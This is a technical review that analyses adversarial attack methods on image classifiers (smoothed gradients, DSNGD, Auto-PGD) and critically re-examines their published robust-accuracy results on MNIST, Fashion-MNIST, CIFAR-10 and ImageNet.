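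Suppose the loss along one pixel is z + 0.3 sin(10z), a steady rise with a ripple on top. Its slope is 1 + 3 cos(10z), which has the wrong sign (negative) at 39% of positions. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ leaves the steady rise unchanged and multiplies the ripple by exp(−50σ²). At σ = 0.1, the slope of the smoothed loss is still negative at 31% of positions. Above σ ≈ 0.15, it is positive everywhere and the small local maxima disappear. The same smoothing would flatten a real peak of similar width.

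An attack with a finite N only estimates this smoothed slope. With independent samples, the variance of the estimate falls as 1/N and its standard deviation as 1/√N. (Schwinn and colleagues give the rate as N^(−1/2) "in variance", but that applies to the standard deviation.) In the ripple example at σ = 0.2, the smoothed slope lies between 0.6 and 1.4, while a single sample has a standard deviation of about 2.1. Averaging ten samples reduces this to 0.67, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.21.

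*Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes the same average as an attack on a classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise. Its own method sums the attack directions at the noisy copies, and it reduces to this case when the directions are the raw gradients. Strictly, the average is the gradient of a smoothed loss, not of a smoothed classifier's loss, and these two losses have different gradients. For example, if two copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average cross-entropy is 1.20, but a classifier that averaged the two probabilities would have a cross-entropy of 0.69.

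Averaging gradients can improve transfer without increasing the number of gradient evaluations. On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues allowed each attack 100 evaluations per image. The plain sign attack took 100 steps of size 1, while the variance-reduced attack took five steps of size 5 and averaged the gradient over 20 copies of the image at each step. Averaging raised transfer success from 50.1% to 80.6% for examples made on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-152, and from 24.1% to 49.2% from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121. The shorter path probably doesn't explain the gain, because in another of their tests the plain attack with five steps of size 5 reached only 15.9% from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121. They did not report white-box success rates for these attacks.

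### One sample per step

The first version of the attack by Schwinn and colleagues, SNGD, followed the same scheme for white-box use, with N = 4 on all datasets. DSNGD replaces the fresh samples by a history. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Start at the clean image with an empty history and set the noise size σ to ε.
2. Draw uniform noise of size σ, add it to the current image $x_t$, and clip every pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1. The result is the sample $\hat x_t$.
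3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $\hat x_t$ and store it.
4. Form the weighted sum of all stored gradients.
5. Move the current image by α along the sign of the sum and project it back into the allowed set.
6. Update σ and return to step 2.

In symbols, steps 2 to 5 are

$$\hat x_i=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}(x_i+\xi_i),\qquad D_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}w_i\,\nabla_x L\big(f(\hat x_i),y\big),\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(D_t)\big).$$

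The attack adds noise only to the point where it computes a gradient. The step starts from the unshifted image $x_t$, so the final adversarial example contains no added noise. Each weight $w_i$ depends on the distance between a stored sample and the current position, with a threshold at σ and a constant β set to 10. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the step, because the attack uses only the sign of the sum.

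Clipping keeps the sample a valid image but doesn't keep it within the perturbation budget. A pixel that has already moved by ε can shift by almost another ε in the sample, so some of the gradients come from images that the attacker isn't allowed to submit. Clipping also makes the noise lopsided at the ends of the pixel range. If the noise is uniform between −σ and σ, a black pixel becomes brighter by σ/4 on average, because clipping removes every shift that would darken it. This matters most on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the background is black.

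The main saving is in gradient evaluations:

| Attack | Where it computes gradients | What it averages at each step | Evaluations for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Current image | Nothing | 200 |
| PGD with a moving average | Current image | All gradients so far | 200 |
| Variance-reduced attack, N = 10 | Ten noisy copies | The ten new gradients | 2,000 |
| DSNGD | One noisy copy | All gradients so far | 200 |

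With a limit of 2,000 evaluations, an attacker can run DSNGD for 200 steps from each of ten starting points, or run the variance-reduced attack once. Schwinn and colleagues used five runs of 400 steps. They found that the benefit of more samples levelled off near N = 500. Drawing 500 new samples at each of 400 steps would take 200,000 evaluations.

The history contains only one gradient at the first step and ten at the tenth. Since σ starts at ε, the first move follows a single gradient taken at a point that may be far from the image, so it is probably less reliable than the first move of plain PGD. The history can match ten fresh samples only after at least ten steps, and only if the old samples are still close enough to the current position.

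Schwinn and colleagues describe the attack's memory use as negligible, which is true for their small images. The weights on past gradients change as the attack changes the image, so it has to store each gradient separately, whereas momentum needs only one running sum. At four bytes per number, 400 gradients take about 5 megabytes for a CIFAR-10 image. For an ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels, they take about 430 megabytes, or 43 gigabytes for a batch of 100.

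### Learning the noise size

The best σ depends on the model, and for SNGD the researchers tuned it by hand on one batch of validation images. They also tried shrinking σ during the attack by dividing it by 1.05 at every step, by 2 at every restart, or both. Dividing by 1.05 at every step halves the noise about every 14 steps. They expected the shrinking noise to keep the attack from alternating around a local optimum, and all three schedules improved the attack on average.

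DSNGD drops the schedule and learns a separate σ for every image during the attack, within the range from 0 to ε. To do this, write the noise as σu, where u is a random pattern of fixed size. If we ignore clipped pixels, the derivative of the loss with respect to σ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma}=\sum_j u_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}(x_t+\sigma u),$$

where j runs over the pixels. Each slope is already available from the gradient that the attack has just computed, so the derivative requires no further pass through the model. The update is

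$$\sigma_{t+1}=\sigma_t-\lambda_\sigma\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma},$$

with a learning rate $\lambda_\sigma$ of 1.

The minus sign is surprising because the attack changes the image to raise the loss but changes σ to lower the loss at the noisy sample. Schwinn and colleagues don't explain the sign where they state the rule. Their results suggest that it is intentional, since σ fell to 0 on models with smooth loss surfaces, as the minus sign would cause it to. It could still be a slip, because they use the vocabulary of descent throughout, even for an attack that ascends.

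Cross-entropy is a convex (upward-curving) function of the class scores. Where the network is linear, the loss is therefore also convex in the pixel values, so noise centred on zero raises its average or leaves it unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to σ is then positive on average, so the minus sign shrinks σ. With a plus sign, σ would grow towards ε on the models where smoothing is least useful.

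On top of a narrow peak, by contrast, noise lowers the average loss, so the minus sign enlarges σ, and the wider sampling may reveal a direction that leads past the peak. This seems sensible at a small local maximum, but the rule would also widen the noise at the highest point in the whole budget, where the attack would do better with precise gradients. The update depends on the curvature of the loss, not on whether a different σ would give a better step direction.

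A single noisy sample is also a poor measure of curvature. Suppose the loss along one pixel is 2z + z²/2, the image is at z = 0, σ is 0.1, and u is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The derivative with respect to σ is then 2.1 or −1.9. The average, 0.1, reflects the curvature but is only about a twentieth as large as either value. The remaining ±2 depends on whether the noise pointed uphill or downhill, so σ makes large random moves around a weak trend.

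The published equation also does not determine how large these moves are. On CIFAR-10, ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, so with a learning rate of 1, any derivative larger than that can move σ across its whole range in one step. If the full budget raises the loss by about 1, roughly linearly, and u is uniform between −1 and 1, a typical derivative is at least 0.3, and the noise would jump between its limits. If the code instead averages the loss over a batch of 100 images, each derivative is a hundred times smaller and σ changes gradually.

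### Neighbours and history compared

With σ = 0 and weights of $(1-\mu)\mu^{t-i}$, the sum $D_t$ becomes the exponential moving average. DSNGD is therefore a form of momentum with added noise and with weights that depend on distance instead of age. Unlike MI-FGSM, DSNGD doesn't divide each gradient by its norm before adding it, so the small gradients of the early steps contribute less to the sum than later ones.

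Each stored gradient is, apart from clipping, a one-sample estimate of the nonlocal gradient at the position where the attack computed it. If the weights add up to 1, we can split the error of the sum, measured against the nonlocal gradient at the current position, into two parts:

$$D_t-G_\sigma(x_t)=\underbrace{\sum_i w_i\big(\nabla_x L(f(\hat x_i),y)-G_\sigma(x_i)\big)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\sum_i w_i\big(G_\sigma(x_i)-G_\sigma(x_t)\big)}_{\text{lag}} .$$

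For simplicity, this comparison treats σ as constant. The variance-reduced attack has no lag because it takes all its samples around the current image, but it must compute extra gradients to keep the sampling error small. In DSNGD, the sampling error shrinks as the history grows, without extra gradient computations, but the lag increases with the distance the image has moved.

The noise helps reduce the sampling error. Under plain momentum with small steps, successive gradients share much of the same roughness. Schwinn and colleagues tried step sizes from ε/40 to ε/2. If the noise is uniform between −ε and ε, its typical shift is 23 times as long as a step of ε/40 and 2.3 times as long as a step of ε/4. The noise therefore makes the errors of successive gradients more nearly independent when steps are small, but helps much less when they are large. It also gives the attack new information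 when the image stops changing or cycles, where a deterministic attack would keep computing the same few gradients.

The lag depends on how far the image moves relative to σ. With σ = ε, a pixel needs 40 steps in one direction to move by σ if each step is ε/40, but only four if each step is ε/4. With the smaller steps, the last few dozen samples therefore come from heavily overlapping neighbourhoods. The lag should be worst early in a run, when most pixels are still moving. Later, many of them stay at the edge of the budget or move back and forth within a narrow range, so old gradients remain relevant for longer.

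With equal weights, the lag would make a pixel overshoot its peak. In the earlier example of a pixel with a parabolic peak at 0.5ε, equal weights carried the pixel on to ε. In a longer run without noise, the sum of gradients then turns negative, the pixel returns to 0, and the cycle repeats. Reducing the weight of distant samples limits these swings, but it also means that fewer gradients contribute much to the average.

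Like DSNGD, the stochastic average gradient method (SAG), which trains models on large datasets, steps along an average of stored gradients. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* lists SAG among the methods that motivated its attack. SAG stores one gradient for each training example and replaces that gradient each time it revisits the example, whereas DSNGD never recomputes a stored gradient and can only reduce its weight.

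Wu and colleagues found that averaging gradients over both neighbours and time gave better transfer than either average alone. They ran five steps of size 5 with momentum alone, with 20 noisy copies per step, and with both. For examples made on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-18, the transfer success rates were 72.7%, 84.5% and 91.1%. Momentum alone used only five gradient evaluations, while the other two attacks used 100 each, so the first two rates don't show which average works better for the same number of evaluations. Adding momentum to the noisy copies required no extra evaluations and raised the transfer rate by 6.6 points.

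## What the sampled-history experiments found

Schwinn and colleagues tested DSNGD on small images and models built to resist attack. It beat PGD on every type of model, usually lowering robust accuracy by one to four percentage points more. Two gains were much larger, both on models whose gradients provided little useful information to plain PGD.

### Models, images and budget

The experiments used MNIST with ε = 0.3, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) with ε = 0.15, and CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Fashion-MNIST had no customary ε, and the researchers chose a smaller value than for MNIST because its pictures contain finer patterns. On each dataset, every attack ran on the same 1,000 random test images, so one image changes a result by 0.1 percentage points.

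The researchers trained 30 networks, five for each combination of dataset and training method, and averaged the results over each group of five. One method, fast adversarial training, makes its adversarial examples with one FGSM step. The other, PGD training, makes them with seven steps of ε/4. Three further models came from the creators of other defences. Two used TRADES, a training method that trades some accuracy on clean images for robustness. The third, a CIFAR-10 model, used HSR, which restricts the network's hidden representations. HSR resists PGD, but stronger attacks had already defeated it.

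Each gradient-based attack split its 2,000 gradient evaluations per image between steps and restarts, and more evaluations generally did not make the attacks more successful. PGD did best with 20 to 400 steps per run, while DSNGD always used 400. The researchers tried the same step sizes for both attacks, from ε/40 to ε/2, and momentum values from 0.5 to 1.0 for the Nesterov versions. PGD was therefore tuned at least as much as DSNGD. However, they kept the step size fixed within each run and did not test momentum below 0.5.

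The experiments also included two other kinds of attack, B&B and SPSA. B&B uses gradients to estimate the decision boundary between a clean image and an adversarial one, and it ran for 2,000 iterations. SPSA needs no gradients because it estimates slopes from the loss at random nearby points. With 100 steps and 8,192 samples per step, it used about 400 times the budget of the other attacks.

### Robust accuracy under each attack

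The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Subtracting a figure from 100 gives the success rate over all test images, including those the model misclassified before the attack.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Nesterov PGD | DSNGD | Nesterov DSNGD | B&B | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast training | 99.2 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 92.8 |
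| MNIST, PGD training | 99.0 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 99.5 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 92.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fast training | 85.4 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 66.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD training | 85.7 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 67.6 | 67.4 | 70.2 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-10, fast training | 83.6 | 43.4 | 44.0 | 37.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 79.7 | 48.4 | 49.6 | 47.0 | 47.2 | 48.6 | 50.5 |
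| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.9 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-10, HSR | 89.3 | 27.1 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 42.1 |

DSNGD beat all the earlier attacks in seven of the nine rows and tied with B&B in the other two. The standard deviations within some groups of five networks are much larger than the gaps between attacks, for example 8 points for fast-trained Fashion-MNIST models, because some networks were more robust than others against every attack. Wherever DSNGD had the best average, it also did best on each individual network, so the large deviations matter less to the comparison.

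The results on the three ready-made models are less certain, since each is a single network. DSNGD fooled the CIFAR-10 TRADES model on 13 more images than PGD did. If DSNGD succeeded on every image where PGD did, plus 13 others, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The same difference would be much weaker evidence if DSNGD alone succeeded on 60 images and PGD alone on 47. The published averages are not detailed enough to tell these cases apart.

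### Where the headline figures come from

According to the abstract, attacks with DSNGD have success rates 0.9% to 27.1% higher than the corresponding attacks without it and are 35% faster on average. The success-rate differences are in percentage points. The largest comes from the HSR model, where PGD left 27.1% of images correctly classified and DSNGD left none. The relative increase in that case, from 72.9% to 100%, is 37%.

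The lower figure, 0.9 points, matches no like-for-like comparison in the table. It appears only as the gap between plain PGD and Nesterov DSNGD on the CIFAR-10 TRADES model. The smallest gap between PGD and DSNGD is 1.3 points, on both TRADES models, and the smallest between the two Nesterov versions is 0.8, on the CIFAR-10 TRADES model. The discrepancy is trivial, but the range gives a poor idea of the typical result. The median gap between PGD and DSNGD is 2.3 points.

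The speed figure comes from a separate timing test on one graphics card. Schwinn and colleagues measured how long each attack took to reach PGD's success rate, and scaled the times so that PGD's was 100. DSNGD took 74 and B&B 389, while SPSA never reached that rate. DSNGD was therefore 35% faster (100/74 = 1.35), taking 26% less time. A DSNGD step takes at least as long as a PGD step, so the saving must come from needing fewer steps.

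Two details make this result hard to interpret. The reported standard deviation for DSNGD is only 1, but its lead over PGD ranged from 1.3 to 27.1 points, and we would expect it to catch up with PGD much sooner where its lead was largest. The first version of the paper also gave a nearly identical figure, 75, for a different measurement, which compared the total running times of PGD and SNGD, the earlier attack with four fresh samples per step. Schwinn and colleagues attributed that saving to fewer backward passes, but this explanation does not apply to DSNGD, which makes one backward pass for every forward pass, as PGD does.

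### Gains over momentum and better starting points

DSNGD also outperformed PGD with Nesterov momentum in every row, by 1.2 to 7.0 points without HSR. Nesterov PGD was a weak baseline, though, since it did worse than plain PGD in six of the nine rows. Compared with the better of the two in each row, DSNGD's lead without HSR is 1.2 to 6.4 points, with a median of 1.8. Adding Nesterov momentum to DSNGD helped in only one row, by 0.2 points.

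The researchers also combined the attacks with output-diversified initialisation (ODI), which uses a few steps (two here) to find more varied starting points. The table again gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Model | PGD + ODI | Nesterov PGD + ODI | DSNGD + ODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast training | 88.6 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MNIST, PGD training | 92.4 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 91.2 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
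| Fashion-MNIST, fast training | 60.4 | 61.4 | 58.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD training | 70.0 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| CIFAR-10, fast training | 42.3 | 42.7 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 47.2 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 57.5 | 57.7 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-10, HSR | 25.1 | 30.5 | 0.0 |

On the CIFAR-10 TRADES model, PGD with ODI left 57.5% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for DSNGD without ODI. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 models, the two were almost equal, at 47.2% and 47.0%. So on the CIFAR-10 models without obvious gradient problems, ODI's two initialization steps helped about as much as DSNGD's whole sampled history. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, so they seem to find different adversarial examples. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ODI made almost no difference, and DSNGD kept its full lead.

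Some of the competitors' results changed between the first and final versions of the paper, although the plain PGD figures stayed the same. Accuracy under PGD with ODI fell from 48.4% to 47.2% on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 models, and accuracy under B&B fell from 45.8% to 37.0% on the fast-trained ones. Different settings could explain these changes, but even the 1.2-point change for PGD with ODI is as large as several of DSNGD's reported gains.

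### Stored gradients against fresh samples

The first version also allows a comparison between the two ways of averaging, since SNGD used as many forward passes as PGD. The table shows how many points each attack gained over PGD, including SNGD with noise that shrank at every step.

| Model | SNGD | SNGD, shrinking noise | DSNGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast training | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| MNIST, PGD training | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
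| MNIST, TRADES | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fast training | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD training | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fast training | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

DSNGD beat the basic SNGD in every comparison. But when the noise shrank during the run, fresh samples worked about as well as past gradients on five of the eight types of model, and slightly better on Fashion-MNIST. Past gradients were clearly better only on the fast-trained and PGD-trained CIFAR-10 models, and somewhat better on the fast-trained MNIST models. Much of DSNGD's gain on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST therefore seems to come from sampling around the image, which doesn't require storing old gradients.

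### Models with misleading gradients

DSNGD gained the most on HSR and on one of the five fast-trained CIFAR-10 networks. Both have obfuscated gradients, which are too small or too irregular to guide an attack. Schwinn and colleagues plotted the fast-trained network's loss along a successful adversarial direction and along a random direction perpendicular to it. The loss surface was almost flat near the clean image and had sharp spikes. DSNGD gained 21.4 points on this network. Its average gain across all five was 6.4 points, so the other four averaged only about 2.7.

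A similar plot for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network showed a much smoother surface, and DSNGD gained only 0.2 points. The first version of the paper had three plots in which the gain fell from 4.1 to 1.2 to 0.1 points as the surface became smoother. Each plot covers two directions around one image, and the researchers acknowledged in that version that such plots only approximate the true surface. The average gains support the pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where DSNGD gained more on fast-trained models than on PGD-trained ones, but not on Fashion-MNIST, where it gained 2.0 points on fast-trained models and 2.4 on PGD-trained ones.

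DSNGD may succeed on such models because it adds gradients without rescaling them. The noise sometimes moves the sample out of the flat region to a point with a useful slope. The gradient there then dominates the sum for many steps, because the near-zero gradients that follow add almost nothing. The Nesterov attack of Lin and colleagues rescales every new gradient to the same total magnitude. If Nesterov PGD followed that formula here, the rescaling could explain why it did worse than plain PGD on HSR, and why Nesterov DSNGD left 12.3% when DSNGD left nothing.

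An evaluator doesn't usually know in advance whether a model's gradients are misleading, so an attack that still works on such models is valuable. SPSA, which was meant to help detect misleading gradients, failed to do so on HSR. An attack that needs no gradients should do comparatively well where gradients fail, but SPSA left HSR with 42.1% accuracy, more than PGD did. B&B exposed the problem, matching DSNGD's result on both HSR and the unusual fast-trained network.

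### Step direction and length of history

Schwinn and colleagues asked whether DSNGD estimates the direction of the final adversarial example more accurately than PGD. On MNIST, they measured the cosine similarity between successive step directions, which rose with the number of stored gradients. A history of 1,000 gradients had about the same effect as 100 fresh samples at every step.

As in Dong and colleagues' momentum experiment, this result doesn't show greater accuracy, because successive sums share almost all their gradients. A direct test would have compared each step with the final perturbation.

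The same experiment provides better evidence for averaging, because the success rate fell when the researchers limited the length of the history. The attack still added noise and computed one gradient per step, so this test separates the effect of the stored gradients from that of the noise. However, it covers only MNIST, and a history of 1,000 gradients is longer than the 400-step runs in the main experiments.

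They also found that giving all stored gradients equal weight made the attack weak. Their rule for weighting them by distance is

$$w_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \|x_t-\hat x_i\|_\infty\le\sigma,\\ e^{-\beta\|x_t-\hat x_i\|_\infty} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Values of β from 5 to 20 performed similarly to the standard value of 10. The rule's effect depends heavily on the perturbation budget ε. A sample can be at most 3ε away from the current position, because the two images can differ by 2ε and the noise can add another ε. On MNIST this maximum distance is 0.9, which gives a weight of about 0.0001. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.094, so the weight never falls below 0.39.

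On CIFAR-10, DSNGD therefore uses roughly a plain sum of all its gradients, much like momentum with μ = 1. The search over μ for Nesterov PGD went up to 1, yet DSNGD still beat Nesterov PGD by 2.6 points on the PGD-trained models, so a long memory alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The noise, the unscaled gradients or the absence of a look-ahead could each have contributed. Testing DSNGD without noise against ordinary momentum would have helped to separate them.

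### The learned noise size

The researchers say that DSNGD can adapt σ optimally to the loss surface. As evidence, they tracked σ for each image in one batch on each of the two plotted CIFAR-10 networks. The value of σ stayed relatively high on the network with the spiky surface and fell towards 0 on the smooth one, where all the sampled gradients pointed the same way and the noise added no information.

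The second result is what a useful rule should produce, but the first has another possible explanation. σ starts at its maximum, so it could have stayed high simply because near-zero gradients barely change it. Large noise may have been right for that network, but the plot can't show that the attack learned this.

The published tests of DSNGD don't compare the learned σ with a range of fixed values, so they don't show that it is optimal. In general, large values of σ weakened the attack and very small ones had little effect.

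### Auto-PGD and later work

Schwinn and colleagues did not compare DSNGD with Auto-PGD, an attack that uses some momentum and reduces its step size automatically. They do cite the paper that introduced Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), as evidence that HSR is weak. Croce and Hein tested HSR and the same two TRADES models on the full test sets, which allows a rough comparison.

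On HSR, tuned PGD reduced accuracy to 27.1% after 2,000 evaluations. Auto-PGD reduced it to 8.16% with the same cross-entropy loss and runs of only 100 steps, so an attacker can achieve about 19 of DSNGD's 27 points of improvement without sampling around the image. The largest gain in the DSNGD paper is therefore mostly due to how badly PGD with a fixed step size does on this one defence. Croce and Hein's full set of four attacks reduced accuracy to 0.28%.

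On the TRADES models, Auto-PGD was the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, leaving 55.28% accuracy to DSNGD's 58.0%, but DSNGD was stronger on MNIST, leaving 89.9% to Auto-PGD's 93.60%. Differences between the test images could explain part of this. A random sample of 1,000 images typically misses the accuracy on the full test set by about 1.6 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for MNIST. The CIFAR-10 sample may also have been unusually hard to attack, because the accuracy originally reported for the TRADES model was 56.43%, well below the 59.3% that tuned PGD left here. Differences between samples wouldn't affect DSNGD's lead over PGD, since both attacked the same images, but they make the comparison with Auto-PGD unreliable.

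No independent group appears to have published a replication of the DSNGD experiments. The results cover only images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and the DSNGD paper leaves ImageNet to future work. Schwinn's next attack paper, *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021), proposes a new loss function for attacks to maximise, Jitter, which raises success rates and produces smaller perturbations on average.

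## Auto-PGD: momentum with an automatic step size

Auto-PGD combines a little momentum with a rule that adjusts the step size during the attack. Croce and Hein designed it because PGD's results depend heavily on its fixed step size, and because the loss soon stops rising no matter how many steps the attack takes. Their appendix compares plain PGD, PGD with momentum and Auto-PGD on 43 models with an L∞ budget, so we can partly separate the effect of momentum from that of the step size.

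### A blend of moves

At each step, Auto-PGD computes where an ordinary PGD step would lead. It then goes only part of the way there and adds a share of its own previous move:

$$z_{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(x_t+\alpha_t\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y))\big),$$

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(x_t+(1-\mu)(z_{t+1}-x_t)+\mu\,(x_t-x_{t-1})\big).$$

Croce and Hein give the new step a weight of 0.75, so the decay factor μ is 0.25. The first step of a run is plain PGD, since there is no previous move.

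MI-FGSM and DSNGD add up gradients and then take the sign of the sum. Auto-PGD takes the sign of each gradient first and averages the resulting moves. Away from the edge of the allowed set, and with a constant step size α, its move settles into

$$x_{t+1}-x_t=0.75\,\alpha\,\big(s_t+0.25\,s_{t-1}+0.0625\,s_{t-2}+\dots\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the sign of the gradient at step t. The weights on all the old signs add up to only a third of the weight on the newest one. A pixel therefore always moves in the direction of its newest slope, and momentum changes only how far it goes. A pixel that keeps going the same way moves by α per step. One that reverses after a long run moves by 0.5α, and one that reverses at every step moves by 0.6α.

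This kind of momentum can't correct a wrong sign. In the earlier example of a noisy slope, averaging the gradients raised net progress from 26% to 85% per step. Auto-PGD averages after taking the signs, which makes the pixel jitter less but leaves the mean of the signs unchanged, so net progress stays at 26%.

Using past moves also helps at the edge of the allowed set. Suppose a pixel has been at its limit for many steps because its gradient kept pointing outward. An attack that averages gradients will have accumulated a large outward average. If the gradients are of equal size and μ = 0.9, the pixel leaves the edge only at the seventh inward gradient. Under Auto-PGD, the projection cancelled the pixel's previous move, leaving it at zero, so the pixel moves inward by 0.75α at the first inward gradient.

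### The step-size rule

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of a pixel's permitted range. With this step size, plain PGD moves every pixel with a non-zero slope to one end of its range and never reaches the values in between. A pixel whose slope reverses at every step swings between −ε and ε under plain PGD, but Auto-PGD's momentum soon narrows the swing to between about −0.43ε and 0.43ε. Croce and Hein say they added momentum because the early steps are large.

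The attack reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and each interval is shorter than the last by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
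- The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint and has not found a higher loss since.

A run that alternates between two points meets the first condition, because at most half of its steps raise the loss. A loop of four points can fail to meet it if the loss rises three times and then drops back. But such a loop never reaches a new maximum loss, so it meets the second condition at a later checkpoint. Doldo and colleagues found loops of both lengths in PGD runs with a fixed step size.

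Whenever the attack halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far, so the smaller steps search around the best candidate rather than the latest one. In the published algorithm, the next momentum term includes a quarter of this jump back. The jump can be as long as 2ε for a pixel, so from the second halving on, the momentum term can outweigh the new gradient step for that one update.

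The rule adds almost no computation, since each step still needs one gradient evaluation, which also provides the loss. The attack has to store only the previous and best images. The user sets only the number of steps. A longer run keeps its large steps for longer, since a run of 1,000 steps can't halve the step size before step 220. The loss therefore rises more slowly at first than in a short run, but ends higher.

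### PGD with and without momentum

Croce and Hein first compared the attacks on four adversarially trained models, using 1,000 test images for each. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and Auto-PGD with limits from 25 to 1,000 steps. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every limit and almost always a lower robust accuracy. The fixed-step runs levelled off early at every step size. Removing momentum from PGD clearly weakened it on MNIST and otherwise changed little. These results suggest that most of Auto-PGD's advantage comes from how it controls the step size.

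The full tables allow a more exact test. Each attack used 100 steps and five restarts, for a total of 500 gradient evaluations per image, and PGD used the same momentum as Auto-PGD. The table below gives robust accuracy in per cent under the cross-entropy loss for seven of the 43 models. Feature scattering is a variant of adversarial training, and the other defences in the table were described earlier.

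| Model | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Momentum, ε/10 | Momentum, ε/4 | Momentum, 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.94 | 44.81 | 44.99 | 44.56 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.28 | 55.24 | 56.24 | 55.25 | 55.21 | 55.30 | 55.08 |
| CIFAR-10, feature scattering | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 | 67.40 | 66.50 | 61.15 | 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10, HSR | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 | 17.06 | 13.33 | 5.57 | 4.48 |
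| MNIST, PGD training | 90.75 | 90.88 | 91.97 | 90.37 | 90.29 | 91.03 | 89.40 |
| MNIST, fast training | 87.16 | 87.40 | 90.19 | 86.51 | 86.30 | 87.23 | 84.74 |
| ImageNet, PGD training | 31.5 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 31.5 | 31.4 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

Results vary a lot between models, so the next table gives medians, calculated from the published results. The figures are in percentage points of robust accuracy, and higher means a larger benefit for the attacker.

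| Models | Adding momentum at ε/10 | Adding momentum at ε/4 | Adding momentum at 2ε | Auto-PGD instead of momentum at ε/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 CIFAR-10 models | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 9 MNIST models | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

On CIFAR-10, the tables support this reading. At a sensible step size, adding momentum typically makes the attack succeed on three more images in ten thousand, and Auto-PGD's other features add another 25. On MNIST, the two contributions are about equal, so step-size control explains only around half of the advantage. The pattern also holds for the two other loss functions in the tables. With a step size of ε/4, momentum gained a median of 0.03 and 0.04 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and 0.66 and 0.70 on MNIST. It isn't clear why MNIST differs. Overly long steps can't fully explain it, because much of the gain from momentum remains at ε/10.

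Momentum has the largest effect when the step size is poorly chosen. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, results vary across the three step sizes by 1.63 points without momentum and by 0.18 points with it. Comparing the two attacks only at 2ε would show a 1.47-point gain from momentum, but a smaller step without momentum provides nearly all of that gain.

Adding momentum to PGD with steps of 2ε weakened the attack on eight of the 31 CIFAR-10 models, by up to 6.7 points. These are the same eight on which plain PGD with steps of 2ε beat the other five versions of PGD. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient methods, and they compare PGD with such large steps to an "informed random search". That would explain the harm, since momentum shortens the swings that let the search cover a wide area. Auto-PGD lost to plain PGD on six of these eight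 models, but it beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of all 43 models.

The HSR result is another reason to discount DSNGD's largest gain. Schwinn and colleagues tried PGD steps only up to ε/2, but plain PGD with steps of 2ε reduces HSR's accuracy to 4.39% here, with a quarter as many evaluations. The experiments must have differed in other ways too, because PGD with steps of ε/4 also did much better here than in their tests. Even so, a larger step can achieve most of what DSNGD achieved on HSR, without averaging.

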